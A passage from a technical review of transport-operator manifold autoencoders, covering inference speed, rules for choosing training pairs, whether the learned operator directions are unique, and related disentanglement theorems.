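Inference is the slowest part of training because every pair in every batch needs its own search. The older method computed the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the combined operator for each pair at every step, a calculation poorly suited to graphics processors. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had criticised this method in 2010 for the amount of computation it required. Connor and colleagues instead approximated the matrix exponential numerically, which let them process many pairs in parallel, and used soft-thresholding for the L1 penalty, whose kink at zero slows ordinary gradient methods. For 100 pairs of faces, the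 average time fell from 101 seconds to 1.67 seconds.

This speed-up of about 60 times makes large experiments feasible. The second phase of their face experiment made 50 passes through 150,000 training images. If each image is the first in one pair per pass, inference alone would take about 88 days at the old speed and a day and a half at the new one.

Computation time still rises steeply with the size of the latent space. Ancelin and colleagues timed a manifold autoencoder with eight operators on batches of 64. A batch took 6.9 seconds with 16 latent numbers, 20.5 seconds with 32, and 320 seconds with 128. Full training on MNIST took 138 hours, compared with 12 minutes for their own method. They cite the 2020 version as their baseline, and their time for 32 latent numbers is about 19 times what Connor and colleagues report per pair, so they probably timed the older kind of inference. Their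 own method also solves an easier problem, because the user specifies each change in advance, such as a rotation or a thicker stroke, and the program applies a known amount of it, so there is no coefficient to infer.

A network can also predict the coefficients for a pair directly, instead of finding them by iterative search. *Manifold Contrastive Learning* found that this made training about 16 times faster on a synthetic rolled-up sheet of 5,000 points. The fit was as good as with the search when the network drew enough random guesses per pair and kept the best one.

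### Circles, digits and walking

Connor and Rozell tested the manifold autoencoder on three datasets whose natural changes return to their starting point. For the concentric circles, they paired each point with one of its 20 nearest neighbours in the latent space, without using any known rotation. This probably worked because the autoencoder had already separated the two rings, so near neighbours lay on the same ring. After the second phase had left only the rotation, they fine-tuned for 100 steps without either penalty, and the rings in the latent space became closer to circular.

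They also used the operators to measure whether two points lie on the same path. Their manifold offset distance is the squared distance that remains after the best move:

d = ‖z₁ − expm(c₁\*Ψ₁ + … + c_M\*Ψ_M) z₀‖²

Here c\* stands for the inferred coefficients. Suppose the rings have radius 1 and 2, z₀ is (1, 0), and ζ is zero. The point (0, 1) is on the same ring as z₀, a quarter turn away. Its ordinary distance from z₀ is 1.41, but its offset distance is zero, because the rotation takes z₀ exactly to it. The point (2, 0) is on the other ring. Its ordinary and offset distances are both 1, since no rotation can bring z₀ any closer. Ordinary distance therefore puts the point on the other ring closer to z₀ than the point on the same ring. When Connor and Rozell used distance alone to predict whether two points shared a ring, ordinary distance did no better than chance. Offset distance separated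 the two cases well, and it improved during fine-tuning.

For the digits, the pairs were the known 6-degree rotations. One of the ten operators became much larger than the others, and the researchers kept only that one. To test it, they inferred the coefficient between two images 1 degree apart and then multiplied it to continue the rotation. Fine-tuning for 7,800 steps extended the clean rotation from about 45 degrees to a full turn. Straight paths still deformed the digit after fine-tuning, so changing the latent space was not enough without the curved path. A VAE that places all its latent vectors on a sphere also deformed the digit, even though its natural paths are curved, because a curved path has to match the particular change in the data.

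Connor and Rozell then tested this on more images. They rotated one upright image of each of the ten digits and matched each rotated image to the nearest upright one. Ordinary distance, distance along the sphere, and offset distance before fine-tuning all did poorly at large angles. Offset distance after fine-tuning worked very well across 50 trials. But the rotated images were copies of the upright ones, so the test does not show that this distance can be used to match rotated digits in different handwriting.

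Connor, Canal and Rozell (2020), in *Variational Autoencoder with Learned Latent Structure*, later built a probabilistic version that does not need pairs. It infers paths between each latent vector and reference examples called anchor points. For rotated digits, the anchors were rotated copies of each training image, so the supervision still came from known rotations. Their operator preserved the digit's identity through about 180 degrees of rotation.

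In the walking data, the pairs came from the time order of the frames. Each frame describes one person's posture with 50 numbers, which the encoder reduced to five. Three of the ten operators passed the size threshold, and each generates a complete walking cycle. One produces a faster walk with more rocking from side to side, while another produces smaller steps and a forward lean. The three overlap heavily, and the inferred coefficients show that the model combines them. When the researchers trained operators directly on the 50 numbers instead, some isolated simpler movements, such as kicking the left foot backwards.

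This experiment needed no fine-tuning because the operators already produced full cycles after the second phase. Starting from a standing pose, the learned path followed the recorded movement through several cycles in walks that were not in the training data. Most of the error came from a slight difference in walking speed between the learned path and the recording.

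## Choosing pairs of points without labels

Connor and Rozell knew how the two images in each pair of rotated digits differed because they had rotated one of them. In most collections of photographs, nobody knows which images differ by only a small natural change, so the training procedure needs a rule for guessing. Connor and colleagues write that the choice of pairs strongly influences which transformations the operators learn. A new rule for choosing them is one of their paper's two main contributions.

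### How the pairs shape the operators

While the autoencoder's weights are fixed, the operators depend on the data only through the latent vectors z₀ and z₁ of each pair. For a small change, the matrix exponential is close to its first-order form, so the operators have to fit the difference between the two:

z₁ − z₀ ≈ (c₁Ψ₁ + … + c_MΨ_M) z₀

If a property never differs within a pair, it adds nothing to the left-hand side, and no operator will represent it. Properties that differ a lot have a disproportionate effect because the objective squares the distance. Leaving out a change that moves latent vectors ten times as far as another incurs a penalty a hundred times as large.

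The choice of pairs can change which operators the objective rewards, as the concentric rings show. Suppose the rings have radii 1 and 2 and hold equally many points. If each point is paired with a close neighbour on its own ring, a rotation explains every pair. If the pairs are random, about half of them join points on different rings, and a rotation cannot move a point between rings. The identity matrix can when used as an operator, because it multiplies every vector by e^c, where c is the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.69 moves a point on the inner ring straight out to the outer one. With random pairs, the same data and objective would therefore reward an operator whose only effect is to move points from one class to the other.

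The table lists the main options for data without transformation labels.

| Members of a pair | Extra information needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two random examples | None | They differ in many ways at once, often including class |
| Two random examples of one class | Class labels | They still differ in many ways at once |
| Two frames close in time | Time order | Camera and background may change more than the object |
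| Nearest neighbours in pixels | None | A slight shift can make two similar pictures distant |
| Nearest neighbours in the latent space | None | Distance there may not match any change a person would recognise |
| Nearest neighbours in a classifier's features | A network trained on other, labelled images | The labels affect which images count as similar |

### Same-class pairs and anchor points

Class labels would remove the pairs that join the two rings, but the remaining pairs would still be a quarter turn apart on average. Photographs are harder, since two random pictures of faces differ in pose, lighting, age and hair at once. Connor and colleagues argue that random pairs, even from one class, probably lie outside each other's neighbourhood on the manifold and so do not represent smooth variations. Inference is also less reliable between distant points.

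Connor, Canal and Rozell designed their probabilistic model, VAELLS (short for Variational Autoencoder with Learned Latent Structure), to train on single examples instead of pairs. It encodes an example, moves the latent vector by random coefficients along the operators, and adds a little noise to get a point z. In place of a VAE's usual Gaussian prior, Connor, Canal and Rozell measure how plausible z is from a short list of N examples a₁, …, a_N, the anchor points:

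p(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ q(z | aᵢ)

The term q(z | aᵢ) is large if the operators can move the encoded anchor aᵢ close to z with small coefficients. Training raises p(z), so the operators have to learn paths from the anchors to the rest of the data. This requires a separate search for coefficients for each pair of anchor and z.

Connor, Canal and Rozell trained VAELLS on ordinary MNIST digits with eight operators and eight anchors per digit, drawn at random from the training images. Sampled variations of a test digit kept its class, while samples from other VAEs sometimes turned into a different digit. But VAELLS compared each training image only with anchors of the same class, which requires a class label for every training image. Standard VAEs train without labels, so some of the advantage probably comes from the labels rather than the operators. A user can in principle choose anchors without regard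 to class, but Connor, Canal and Rozell state that training on datasets with several classes needs the labels.

The anchors barely moved during training, so in practice VAELLS pairs each example with a fixed handful of others from its class. With only eight anchors for the digit 3, some 3s will be far from some of the anchors. The researchers therefore added an option to count only the anchor that the current operators can carry closest to z with the smallest penalty, which they used to learn a rolled-up sheet.

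In that experiment, VAELLS could learn the sheet with three, four, six or eight randomly placed anchors, but it sometimes failed even when they were evenly spread. The researchers then trained it ten times with the same anchors and initial network weights, changing only the random starting values of the operator. Of the five outcomes they show, two follow the roll and three do not. So a good choice of partners does not guarantee that the model learns the right operator, and a failed run does not by itself show that the partners were badly chosen.

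### Frames close in time

Consecutive video frames provide pairs without labels, and the two frames are usually close together. But camera movement can dominate the differences between them, as it did in the early experiments on aerial film.

Researchers who train robots from video have recently studied the same problem. A latent action model compresses the change between two frames into a short code meant to describe what the robot or person did. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear version and connects it to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. So if the background changes more than the robot's arm does, the code will probably describe the background. The paper shows why cleaning the data, augmenting it, or also training the model to predict known actions can help.

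Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, added background changes to such a model. They found that minimising the usual reconstruction error makes the code carry information about the later frame's background, and that learning in a representation that concentrates on the agent reduces this interference. Experiments with linear and nonlinear models confirmed their analysis. Neither group used transport operators, but their findings should still apply, since operators are also learned from unlabelled differences between two examples.

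Someone who can intervene in the data has more ways to choose pairs. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) presents a method that requires only knowing that the same action was applied to a collection of samples, without a label for the action. A biologist might know, for example, that ten cell cultures received the same treatment, without knowing what it does to them. This is more information than time order provides, and an existing collection of portraits doesn't include it. Ancelin and colleagues' method needs even more information, because users specify every transformation in advance. Each operator therefore has a known meaning, but the method can't discover new transformations.

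### Plain nearest neighbours

For a collection of still images, the simplest rule is to pair each image with the one most similar to it. Hashimoto and colleagues used this rule in 2017, several years before the perceptual one, and learned recognisable transformations from it. They worked on the images directly, without an autoencoder. For an image xᵢ and its nearest neighbour x̄ᵢ, they looked for a matrix A and a coefficient tᵢ such that

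x̄ᵢ ≈ xᵢ + tᵢAxᵢ

This is the first-order formula. Hashimoto and colleagues justify it by noting that nearest neighbours get arbitrarily close as a dataset grows, but on a manifold of many dimensions they do so extremely slowly. The typical distance to the nearest of n points on a K-dimensional manifold shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/K). Halving that distance takes 8 times as much data if K is 3, but about a million times as much if K is 20, a dimension within the range that Pope and colleagues estimated for celebrity faces. A face's nearest neighbour may therefore not be very close, whichever distance measure one uses.

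With several transformations, each pair has one coefficient per matrix, and the coefficients and matrices are both unknown. Because they multiply each other, an ordinary search can get stuck in a local minimum. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this in three steps:

1. They give every pair its own matrix, which absorbs the coefficients. If K transformations explain all the pairs, then all these matrices are combinations of the same K matrices. Writing each one out as a row of a large table gives a table of rank K.
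2. They replace the requirement of rank K with a penalty on the sum of the table's singular values, which favours low rank. The problem is then convex, so it has no local minima other than the best solution.
3. They shrink the table, which would have a million entries per row for images of 1,000 numbers. They build each matrix as a weighted sum of simple matrices (x̄ⱼ − xⱼ)xⱼᵀ, one for each of a sample of pairs, and learn only the weights. Applied to an image x, such a matrix produces the change observed in pair j, scaled by the inner product of x and xⱼ.

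If the first-order formula holds exactly and there is only one transformation, as many sampled pairs as the image has pixel values are provably enough to reconstruct the transformation's matrix. For K transformations, the number of samples needed for an approximate reconstruction grows in proportion to K² times the number of pixel values. Different mixtures of the K matrices fit the pairs equally well, so the method uses the mixture whose coefficients are uncorrelated across the data.

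The recovery test applied known transformations to subsets of 50 celebrity photographs, each shrunk to 18 by 18 pixels. For a single horizontal shift, the convex method followed by gradient descent reached the same low error on every subset. Gradient descent alone, even with restarts, succeeded on some subsets and got stuck on others. The convex method alone did not reach a low error, because its penalty does not force the solution to contain exactly one transformation. Miao and Rao's statistical procedure did worst and took the longest. The combined method also did best when rotations and shifts in both directions occurred together.

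This is good evidence that the optimisation works. Whether it is also evidence about choosing pairs is less clear, because the description of the test doesn't specify whether the program had to find each image's partner or was given it. The tests on unmodified images are more relevant here. The method took ten minutes to learn five transformations from 20,000 handwritten digits. These included line thickness, rotation, blur and the size of the loops in digits such as 0 and 9. Some also worked on handwritten Kannada, a script absent from the training data. None of the five described which digit an image shows, probably because the nearest neighbour of a 4, for example, is nearly always another 4. By contrast, the first principal component of the same data adds a zero to every picture.

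The face experiment used principal component analysis to reduce each photograph from 116,412 numbers to 1,000, then learned 20 transformations. Some changed sharpness or contrast, and one added a smile. The evidence for faces and digits consists of example traversals, with no measure of how consistently each transformation works. These examples still weaken the case that choosing pairs requires a sophisticated measure of similarity. However, MNIST digits are centred, and the CelebA photographs are cropped to put the eyes in roughly the same place. Pixel distances are much less useful when objects can appear anywhere in the frame.

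### The perceptual rule

Connor and colleagues give two reasons for not using ordinary distances. Earlier work had found nearest neighbours unreliable in spaces of many dimensions, and distances in an autoencoder's latent space may not reflect the changes that matter to a person. They turned instead to the features of a pretrained classifier, which other researchers had found to be a good substitute for visual similarity. Their rule pairs an image x₀ with

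x₁ = argmin ‖r(x₀) − r(x)‖²

where x ranges over the other images in the dataset. Here r(x) is the list of activations in the last layer before the class scores, the "pre-logit" layer, of a ResNet-18. This is a standard image classifier with 18 layers, and theirs had been trained on ImageNet. In practice they do not always take the closest image but pick one at random from the five closest. They used the same network and the same number of neighbours for digits, clothing and faces.

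The method uses the classifier only to choose the pairs. It still learns the operators in the autoencoder's latent space, which was created without the classifier. Two points in a pair can therefore be close according to the classifier but some distance apart in the latent space, which seems to be the point of the method. In one example, the nearest image to a photograph of a bald man shows another bald man, although the two photographs are quite different pixel by pixel.

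The number of neighbours to consider is a compromise. Because of the L1 penalty, the operators learn nothing from a pair that is too close, while a distant pair may mix several changes or cross into another class. *Manifold Contrastive Learning with Variational Lie Group Operators* drew each point's partner from its 20th to 60th nearest neighbours in an experiment on a synthetic rolled-up sheet. The data had 5,000 points on a two-dimensional surface, so even the 60th neighbour was close, whereas in a collection of faces the fifth may already be fairly different.

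### The test on handwritten digits

Connor and colleagues tested their rule against only one alternative, nearest neighbours in the latent space, and only on MNIST. Perceptual neighbours gave eigenvalues with smaller real parts for all but one operator, and paths closer to closed loops. The researchers conclude that perceptual pairs are more likely to give identity-preserving operators.

There are several reasons to treat this as a preliminary result:

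- Six of the 16 operators in their MNIST model shrank to zero, and an operator that does nothing counts as perfectly stable. Part of the advantage may therefore come from operators that are not in use.
- The real parts depend on an operator's scale as well as on its path. The researchers adjusted for this on faces but describe no such adjustment for the digits.
- The test measures stability and not identity. Checking how often each set of operators turns one digit into another would have been more direct, and they already had a classifier that could do it.
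- They report no repeated runs, although the VAELLS experiments had shown that the starting values of an operator can decide whether training succeeds.

The plotted paths are stronger evidence than the eigenvalues, because they show several operators learned from latent neighbours sending latent values towards infinity. Perceptual pairs probably did help on MNIST, but the comparison does not include pairs from the same class or pairs of pixel neighbours. Hashimoto and colleagues had already learned sensible transformations of the same digits from pixel neighbours. Connor and colleagues show that the perceptual rule produces recognisable operators for faces and clothing, where it should matter most, but they do not show that another rule would have done worse.

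### How a distance measure selects what the operators learn

A made-up example shows what kind of influence to expect from a distance measure. Suppose that images vary in only two properties, a and b, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the squared distance between the features of two images is

100Δa² + Δb²

This measure is ten times as sensitive to a as to b. In a collection of 10,000 images, the five nearest neighbours of a typical image fall in an ellipse that extends about 0.04 from it along b and 0.004 along a. The two images in a pair therefore differ about ten times as much in b as in a. If the autoencoder's latent space represents both properties on the same scale, b accounts for about 99% of the squared distance between paired latent vectors, so the operators will mostly describe b.

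The L1 penalty can completely remove the operator for a. Say there is one operator for each property, a coefficient of 1 moves a point by 1, and the penalty weight ζ is 0.01. Any change smaller than 0.01 then gets a coefficient of zero. The change in a is that small in practically every pair, while the change in b is that small in only about a third of them. Because almost no pair uses the operator for a, the size penalty shrinks it to zero. Someone looking at the remaining operator might conclude that the images vary only in b, even though a varies just as much across the collection.

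If this reasoning is right, a distance measure favours the directions it is insensitive to, but only up to a point, because the method needs pairs that are close together. A measure that ignored b entirely would pair images with unrelated values of b. These values would differ on average by a third of the full range, which is too much to count as a small change.

This differs from the advice for latent action models. Lee and colleagues recommend a representation that focuses on the agent, because their model learns from differences within that representation. The perceptual rule uses its classifier only to select pairs. If the goal is to learn about smiles, the classifier should ideally be sensitive to everything except smiles, so that the two faces in a pair match in pose, lighting and background but not in expression. The learning happens in the latent space, which should be sensitive to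 smiles.

An ImageNet classifier is presumably most sensitive to whatever distinguishes ImageNet's categories, such as texture and the shapes of parts. It is hard to predict what this means for a collection of faces. One of Connor and colleagues' operators alters the hairline and fringe, even though they observe that perceptual neighbours tend to share characteristics like hair style. Small differences in hair across many pairs were apparently enough, since an operator can extend a small change into a large one. The bias is therefore only a tendency, and its strength in real data is unknown.

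### Do ImageNet features bring labels back in?

Critics can object that this method is not really unsupervised, because its measure of similarity comes from the human sorting behind ImageNet. If the annotators had sorted the same photographs by lighting or mood, the classifier would pick different neighbours, and the operators would learn different changes. On this view, the method still uses labels indirectly, and their influence is harder to notice than that of explicit labels.

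Nobody labelled transformations or adapted the classifier to the new data. The same network was used to choose the pairs for MNIST, even though ImageNet has no digit categories. Someone with a new collection of images can apply the rule without labelling anything.

Both points seem correct because they answer different questions. Operators learned without transformation labels do not necessarily reveal how the data vary independently of human categories, and the example of a and b suggests that they probably do not. The face experiments have a related weakness. To measure which attributes an operator changes, Connor and colleagues used a second classifier, a fine-tuned ResNet-18 that was also pretrained on ImageNet. If ImageNet training leaves a network insensitive to some property of faces, it could affect both the choice of pairs and the measurement.

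The labels may not make much difference, though this would have to be tested. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared several kinds of network features with people's judgements of which images look alike. Features from networks trained with labels agreed well with people, and far better than the classic formulas did. So did features from self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, and even features from unsupervised networks. But two measures can agree with people equally well on average and still pick different neighbours for a given face, so these results don't settle what the operators would learn.

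Self-supervised features also depend on human choices, including how to alter the training images. DINO, a widely used method, randomly alters small patches and larger views of an image, then trains one network to give the same output for the patches as a second network gives for the larger views. *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (2026) points out that with unlimited data and training time, such a network would discard all the information that the alterations change. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) uses this effect, arguing that DINO's training makes the features roughly insensitive to colour and contrast, which helps to match CT and MRI scans of the same anatomy. If this insensitivity works as in the example above, DINO neighbours would differ more in colour and contrast, and operators trained on them would tend to learn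 those changes.

One way to test this would be to train the same manifold autoencoder twice on the same faces, once with pairs from an ImageNet classifier and once with pairs from DINO, and compare the operators. If the two sets of operators were similar, the objection would be much weaker. Connor and colleagues did not try this. The closest recent work is *Vibe Spaces*, a method for blending two pictures, such as a violinist and a guitarist, through their most relevant shared attributes.

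In *Vibe Spaces for Creatively Connecting and Expressing Visual Concepts*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide each picture into patches and link the patches by how similar their DINO features are. They use these links to compute a space of about six dimensions. A straight line in this space corresponds to a curved path through the features of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. An image generator turns points on that path into pictures that blend the original pair. People rated the blends as more creative and coherent than those of existing methods. A user can also supply a second pair to exclude a change. In one example, the first pair differs in rotation and style and the second pair differs only in style, so the blend changes only the rotation.

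This shows that similarities learned without category labels can guide a meaningful curved path between two images. However, the user chooses the images, and the method trains a new space for each blend in under 30 seconds, so it does not learn directions that apply across a whole collection. Yang and colleagues also do not compare DINO's neighbours with those of an ImageNet classifier, so it is still unclear how much the transport operators for faces depend on ImageNet's labels.

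## Whether the learned directions are unique

Two sets of operators may fit the same training pairs equally well, even if only one contains an operator whose traversal appears to add a smile. Whether finding that operator shows that the autoencoder represents smiling along this direction therefore depends on what made the training procedure choose one set over the other.

### Any mixture of the operators fits equally well

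The operators affect the fit only through the sum c₁Ψ₁ + … + c_MΨ_M, and different operators can produce the same sum. For example, suppose operator S adds a smile and operator T turns the head to the right. They could be replaced with S + T, which adds a smile while turning the head right, and S − T, which adds a smile while turning it left. A pair of images that needed the coefficients a and b would then need (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. The sum would still be aS + bT, so the path and the decoded images would be the same.

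Hashimoto and colleagues state the general rule. Any invertible M-by-M matrix W gives an equivalent set of operators, as long as the coefficients undergo the inverse mixing:

Ψ′ᵢ = Σₖ WᵢₖΨₖ and c′ = (W⁻¹)ᵀc

They use the first-order formula, but the rule also holds for the exponential because the operators are mixed before the exponential is taken. A good fit can therefore determine which matrices the operators can form in combination, but not the individual operators. For the 40 face operators, the mixing matrix W has 1,600 free entries.

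The penalty on the size of the operators removes some of this freedom by ruling out mixtures with needlessly large entries. It doesn't rule out an orthogonal W, which only rotates or reflects the set, because the sum of the squared entries of all the operators stays the same. Of the terms in the objective for the operators, only the L1 penalty can differ between sets related in this way.

### Uncorrelated coefficients

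Hashimoto and colleagues choose the mixture with uncorrelated coefficients because, in a collection of photographs, sharpness should have nothing to do with lighting. To find it, they compute the singular value decomposition of the table Z, which has the combined matrix of each pair as a row:

Z = USVᵀ

The columns of U are the new coefficients. Each column of V, reshaped into a matrix and multiplied by its singular value from S, is a new operator. If the original coefficients average zero, the new ones are uncorrelated. The new operators are also orthogonal, meaning that the entry-by-entry products of any two sum to zero. In their tests on small photographs with known rotations and shifts, gradient descent recovered the transformations substantially less well without this step.

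The researchers describe uncorrelated coefficients as only a necessary condition for separating the factors. The condition does not determine a unique pair of operators when two transformations account for equal amounts of change. Their singular values are then equal, and rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives new operators that are still orthogonal and have coefficients that are still uncorrelated.

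When no singular values are tied, the learned directions are unique. They can still be wrong, because singular value decomposition returns orthogonal directions and the true transformations need not be orthogonal. In the plane, for example, [[0, −1], [1, 0]] generates rotations and [[0, 1], [0, 0]] generates a horizontal shear. The sum of their entrywise products is −1 rather than 0, so they are not orthogonal and the decomposition cannot return both.

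Uncorrelated coefficients may also be strongly dependent. Suppose that one coefficient b is distributed symmetrically around zero and another equals b² minus its average. The first determines the second, but their correlation is zero. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial data with two hidden factors related in this way, constructed so that the second factor does not affect the covariances. Principal component analysis therefore misses the second factor, while an autoencoder with a single nonlinear hidden unit can recover both. The data contain no transformations, but the singular value decomposition of Z also uses only second-order statistics, so it cannot detect this kind of dependence either.

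### How sparsity can break the tie

The L1 penalty can distinguish between sets of operators that the other terms treat as equal. Suppose there are two factors, each with its own operator, and each pair differs in one factor by 1. The coefficients are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the L1 penalty is 1. If the set of operators is rotated by 45 degrees, every pair requires both operators, with coefficients of size 0.71, and the penalty rises to 1.41. For a rotation of θ from 0 to 90 degrees, the penalty is cos θ + sin θ, which is smallest at 0 and 90 degrees, where each operator changes one factor. A penalty on the squared coefficients would not distinguish between these sets, because cos²θ + sin²θ is 1 at every angle.

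This works because the factors change one at a time. If both factors change by 1 in every pair, the original operators have a penalty of 2, while the turned ones have a penalty of only 1.41 because one of them produces the whole change. Minimising the penalty then selects the wrong operators. If some pairs change one factor and the others change both, with equal changes as common as opposite ones, the original operators have the lower average penalty only if more than 59% of the pairs change a single factor. If the two changes are independent Gaussians of equal spread, the average penalty is the same at every angle, so sparsity gives no information about which operators are correct.

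Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured how factors change in real video by tracking the position and size of objects across more than 300,000 transitions between frames. Most changes were tiny and a few were large. They fitted these changes with a family of distributions that has a shape parameter α. Setting α to 2 gives a Gaussian, 1 gives the Laplace distribution, which corresponds to an L1 penalty, and smaller values give sparser distributions. The best fit was an α of around 0.5.

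They also proved that sparse changes are enough to identify the factors, apart from their order and signs, if the factors change independently of one another, α is below 2, and the model assumes the correct distribution. In outline, the proof shows that a wrong model could differ from the true one only by a rotation or reflection of the factors. A rotated model would produce diagonal changes where the real pairs show mostly horizontal and vertical ones, so it could not match the data.

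The videos support the assumption of sparsity but not of independence. An object that moves towards the camera changes in both position and apparent size, and Klindt and colleagues found complex dependencies of this kind. The proof also covers factors that change by addition, not by matrix exponentials, so it makes the L1 penalty a reasonable choice for transport operators but does not guarantee that the learned directions are unique.

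### Sparse and dense coefficients on faces

Connor and colleagues expected sparsity to make each operator change a single attribute of a face. They tested this with 5,000 random pairs, in part by comparing the eigenvalues of face operators with few nonzero coefficients (sparse) to those of face operators with all coefficients in use (dense).

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in reaching the second image's latent vector | 0.00102 | 0.00028 |
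| Median largest real part of the eigenvalues, after normalisation | 0.0106 | 0.0308 |
| How the model finds coefficients | Iterative search for each pair | A network with two hidden layers |
| Penalty on coefficients | L1 | L2 |
| Training | In phases | End to end |

The dense operators had less than a third of the error of the sparse ones, as expected from a model that can use all its operators. For the traversals, the researchers chose four operators from each model and varied each one's coefficient up to five times its typical size in both directions. They judged the sparse traversals more meaningful and sharper.

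This agrees with the argument about angles. An L2 penalty is the same for every rotation of the operators, so it does not favor operators that each change one attribute. But the two models differ in all of the last three rows of the table, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity. The dense model's network and its end-to-end training could each have affected the operators. This training included the autoencoder, so the two models also have different latent spaces, which makes their errors hard to compare.

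The researchers judged meaning by inspecting eight operators themselves. They could have used their existing face-attribute classifier to count how many attributes each operator changes. A cleaner test would keep the search and the training phases unchanged and lower only the weight ζ of the L1 penalty.

### The impossibility theorem

The mixing problem is a special case of a more general one. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can find a disentangled representation of arbitrary data from single, unlabelled examples. They showed that for two or more independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z.

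For two independent standard Gaussians, f can be a rotation by 45 degrees, because rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For other distributions, f can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. A generator that takes f(z) as input, inverts f, and then applies the original generator produces the same images with the same frequencies. A learner that sees only images therefore cannot tell which set of factors is the true one, however many images it sees, and a representation that separates one set must mix the other.

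*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for structure that real data may have. A training method may favour the true factors over the mixed ones. The theorem implies only that success depends on such a preference and that the preference has to match the data.

Locatello and colleagues then looked for such preferences in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors, using six kinds of VAE, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts. The random start and the penalty strength mattered more than the kind of VAE. Some models separated the factors well, but they found no way to recognise these models without access to the true factors.

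The theorem still affects operators learned from pairs of nearest neighbours. Which images are neighbours depends only on the images and the distance measure, so two generators that produce the same images also produce the same pairs. Pairing images this way therefore adds no information beyond what the distance measure contains. Choosing between the two generators still requires an assumption, such as that neighbours differ in only a few of the true factors.

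### When pairs restore uniqueness

Pairs can add information if they were collected as pairs rather than matched by searching the dataset. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, consider pairs in which some factors have exactly the same value and the rest take new random values. The learner isn't told which factors changed. They prove that every model that reproduces the distribution of such pairs must separate the factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each one.

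The proof requires independent, continuous factors, a smooth and invertible generator, and a known value of k. The set of shared factors must also vary between pairs, so that for each factor, the sets for two randomly chosen pairs have some chance of overlapping in that factor alone. Read literally, this condition excludes very similar pairs. With ten factors, two sets of equal size can overlap in just one factor only if each contains at most five, so at least five factors must change within each pair. This limit may come from the method of proof rather than the problem itself.

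Their practical method is less strict and does not require k to be known. For each pair of images, it measures how much each latent coordinate differs, then makes the coordinates that differ least equal by averaging them across the two images. In a study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including photographs of a robot arm, it reliably learned disentangled representations.

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, drop the assumption that factors are independent. They assume that an agent applies the same unknown set of changes to every example, as when someone nudges each of several balls on a table. If the changes are varied enough, the learner recovers the balls' positions up to an invertible affine map (a linear mixing plus a shift). The operators have nearly the same ambiguity. If each nudge also moves only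 one ball along one coordinate, and the learner assumes this, only the order and scale of the coordinates remain undetermined. But if the agent always moves a ball in both coordinates at once, the two remain mixed. By the same reasoning, if smiling always raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, no collection of pairs will separate these changes, and perhaps they should not be separated.

Another difficulty, which *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) calls the reference ambiguity, can arise when the pairs always share the same factor. For example, if each pair shows the same car from two angles, a model could use a coordinate that turns some cars left and others right and still reproduce every pair correctly, even with unlimited data. A transport operator can behave in the same way because it moves z and −z in opposite directions. If smiling faces lay on both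 sides of the origin, one operator could add a smile on one side and remove it on the other.

### What perceptual neighbours satisfy

The perceptual neighbours that Connor and colleagues use as pairs meet few of the conditions in these theorems.

| Condition | Theorem that needs it | Do perceptual neighbours of faces meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factors vary continuously | All three | Partly: pose does, but glasses are present or absent |
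| Factors are independent | Shared factors; sparse changes in video | No: beards, for example, depend on sex and age |
| Some factors are exactly equal within a pair | Shared factors | Rarely: neighbours are similar in many ways but identical in few |
| The shared factors vary at random | Shared factors | Doubtful: the classifier affects which factors differ |
| Most changes are tiny and a few are large | Sparse changes in video | Unknown |
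| Every example undergoes the same set of changes | Sparse perturbations | No: each face has its own neighbours |

One reason to doubt that the changes are sparse is that, in a very large collection, the nearest neighbours of an image fill a small ellipsoid around it, and most points in an ellipsoid differ from its centre in every factor. In the earlier example of the properties a and b, neighbours spread ten times as far along one axis as along the other. With operators of equal size, the average L1 penalty is then proportional to 11 if the operators follow the two axes and to 14.2 if they are turned by 45 degrees. The penalty therefore selects the axes of the ellipsoid, which depend on the classifier's distance measure. If these axes are tilted relative to the true factors, the operators will be tilted too, and if the ellipsoid is round, the penalty does not select any direction.

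Real collections of faces are far less dense than this, so the differences between neighbours may well be sparser. This would be easy to check by counting how many of CelebA's labelled attributes differ within each pair of neighbours.

### Separating factors by geometry

*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (Pfau, Higgins and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Geometric Manifold Component Estimator (GEOMANCER), which relies on the curvature of the data manifold rather than on sparsity or independent factors. If you carry an arrow from the north pole of a globe down to the equator, a quarter of the way round, and back to the pole, without turning it relative to the surface, it returns pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. Mathematicians call this effect holonomy.

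Suppose a manifold combines two independent factors, such as the pose of an object and the position of a lamp. Carrying an arrow around a loop can turn one pose direction into another, but it never turns a pose direction into a lamp direction. Conversely, de Rham proved that, under certain conditions, if carrying arrows around loops never mixes one set of directions with the rest, the manifold is a product of separate factors.

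Nobody can check every loop, so GEOMANCER approximates the result in four steps:

1. It links each data point to its nearest neighbours and uses principal component analysis to find the local directions of the manifold.
2. For each link, it computes the rotation that best lines up the local directions at the two ends.
3. It puts these rotations into one large matrix and finds the eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to zero. These describe sets of directions that hardly change as they spread from point to point.
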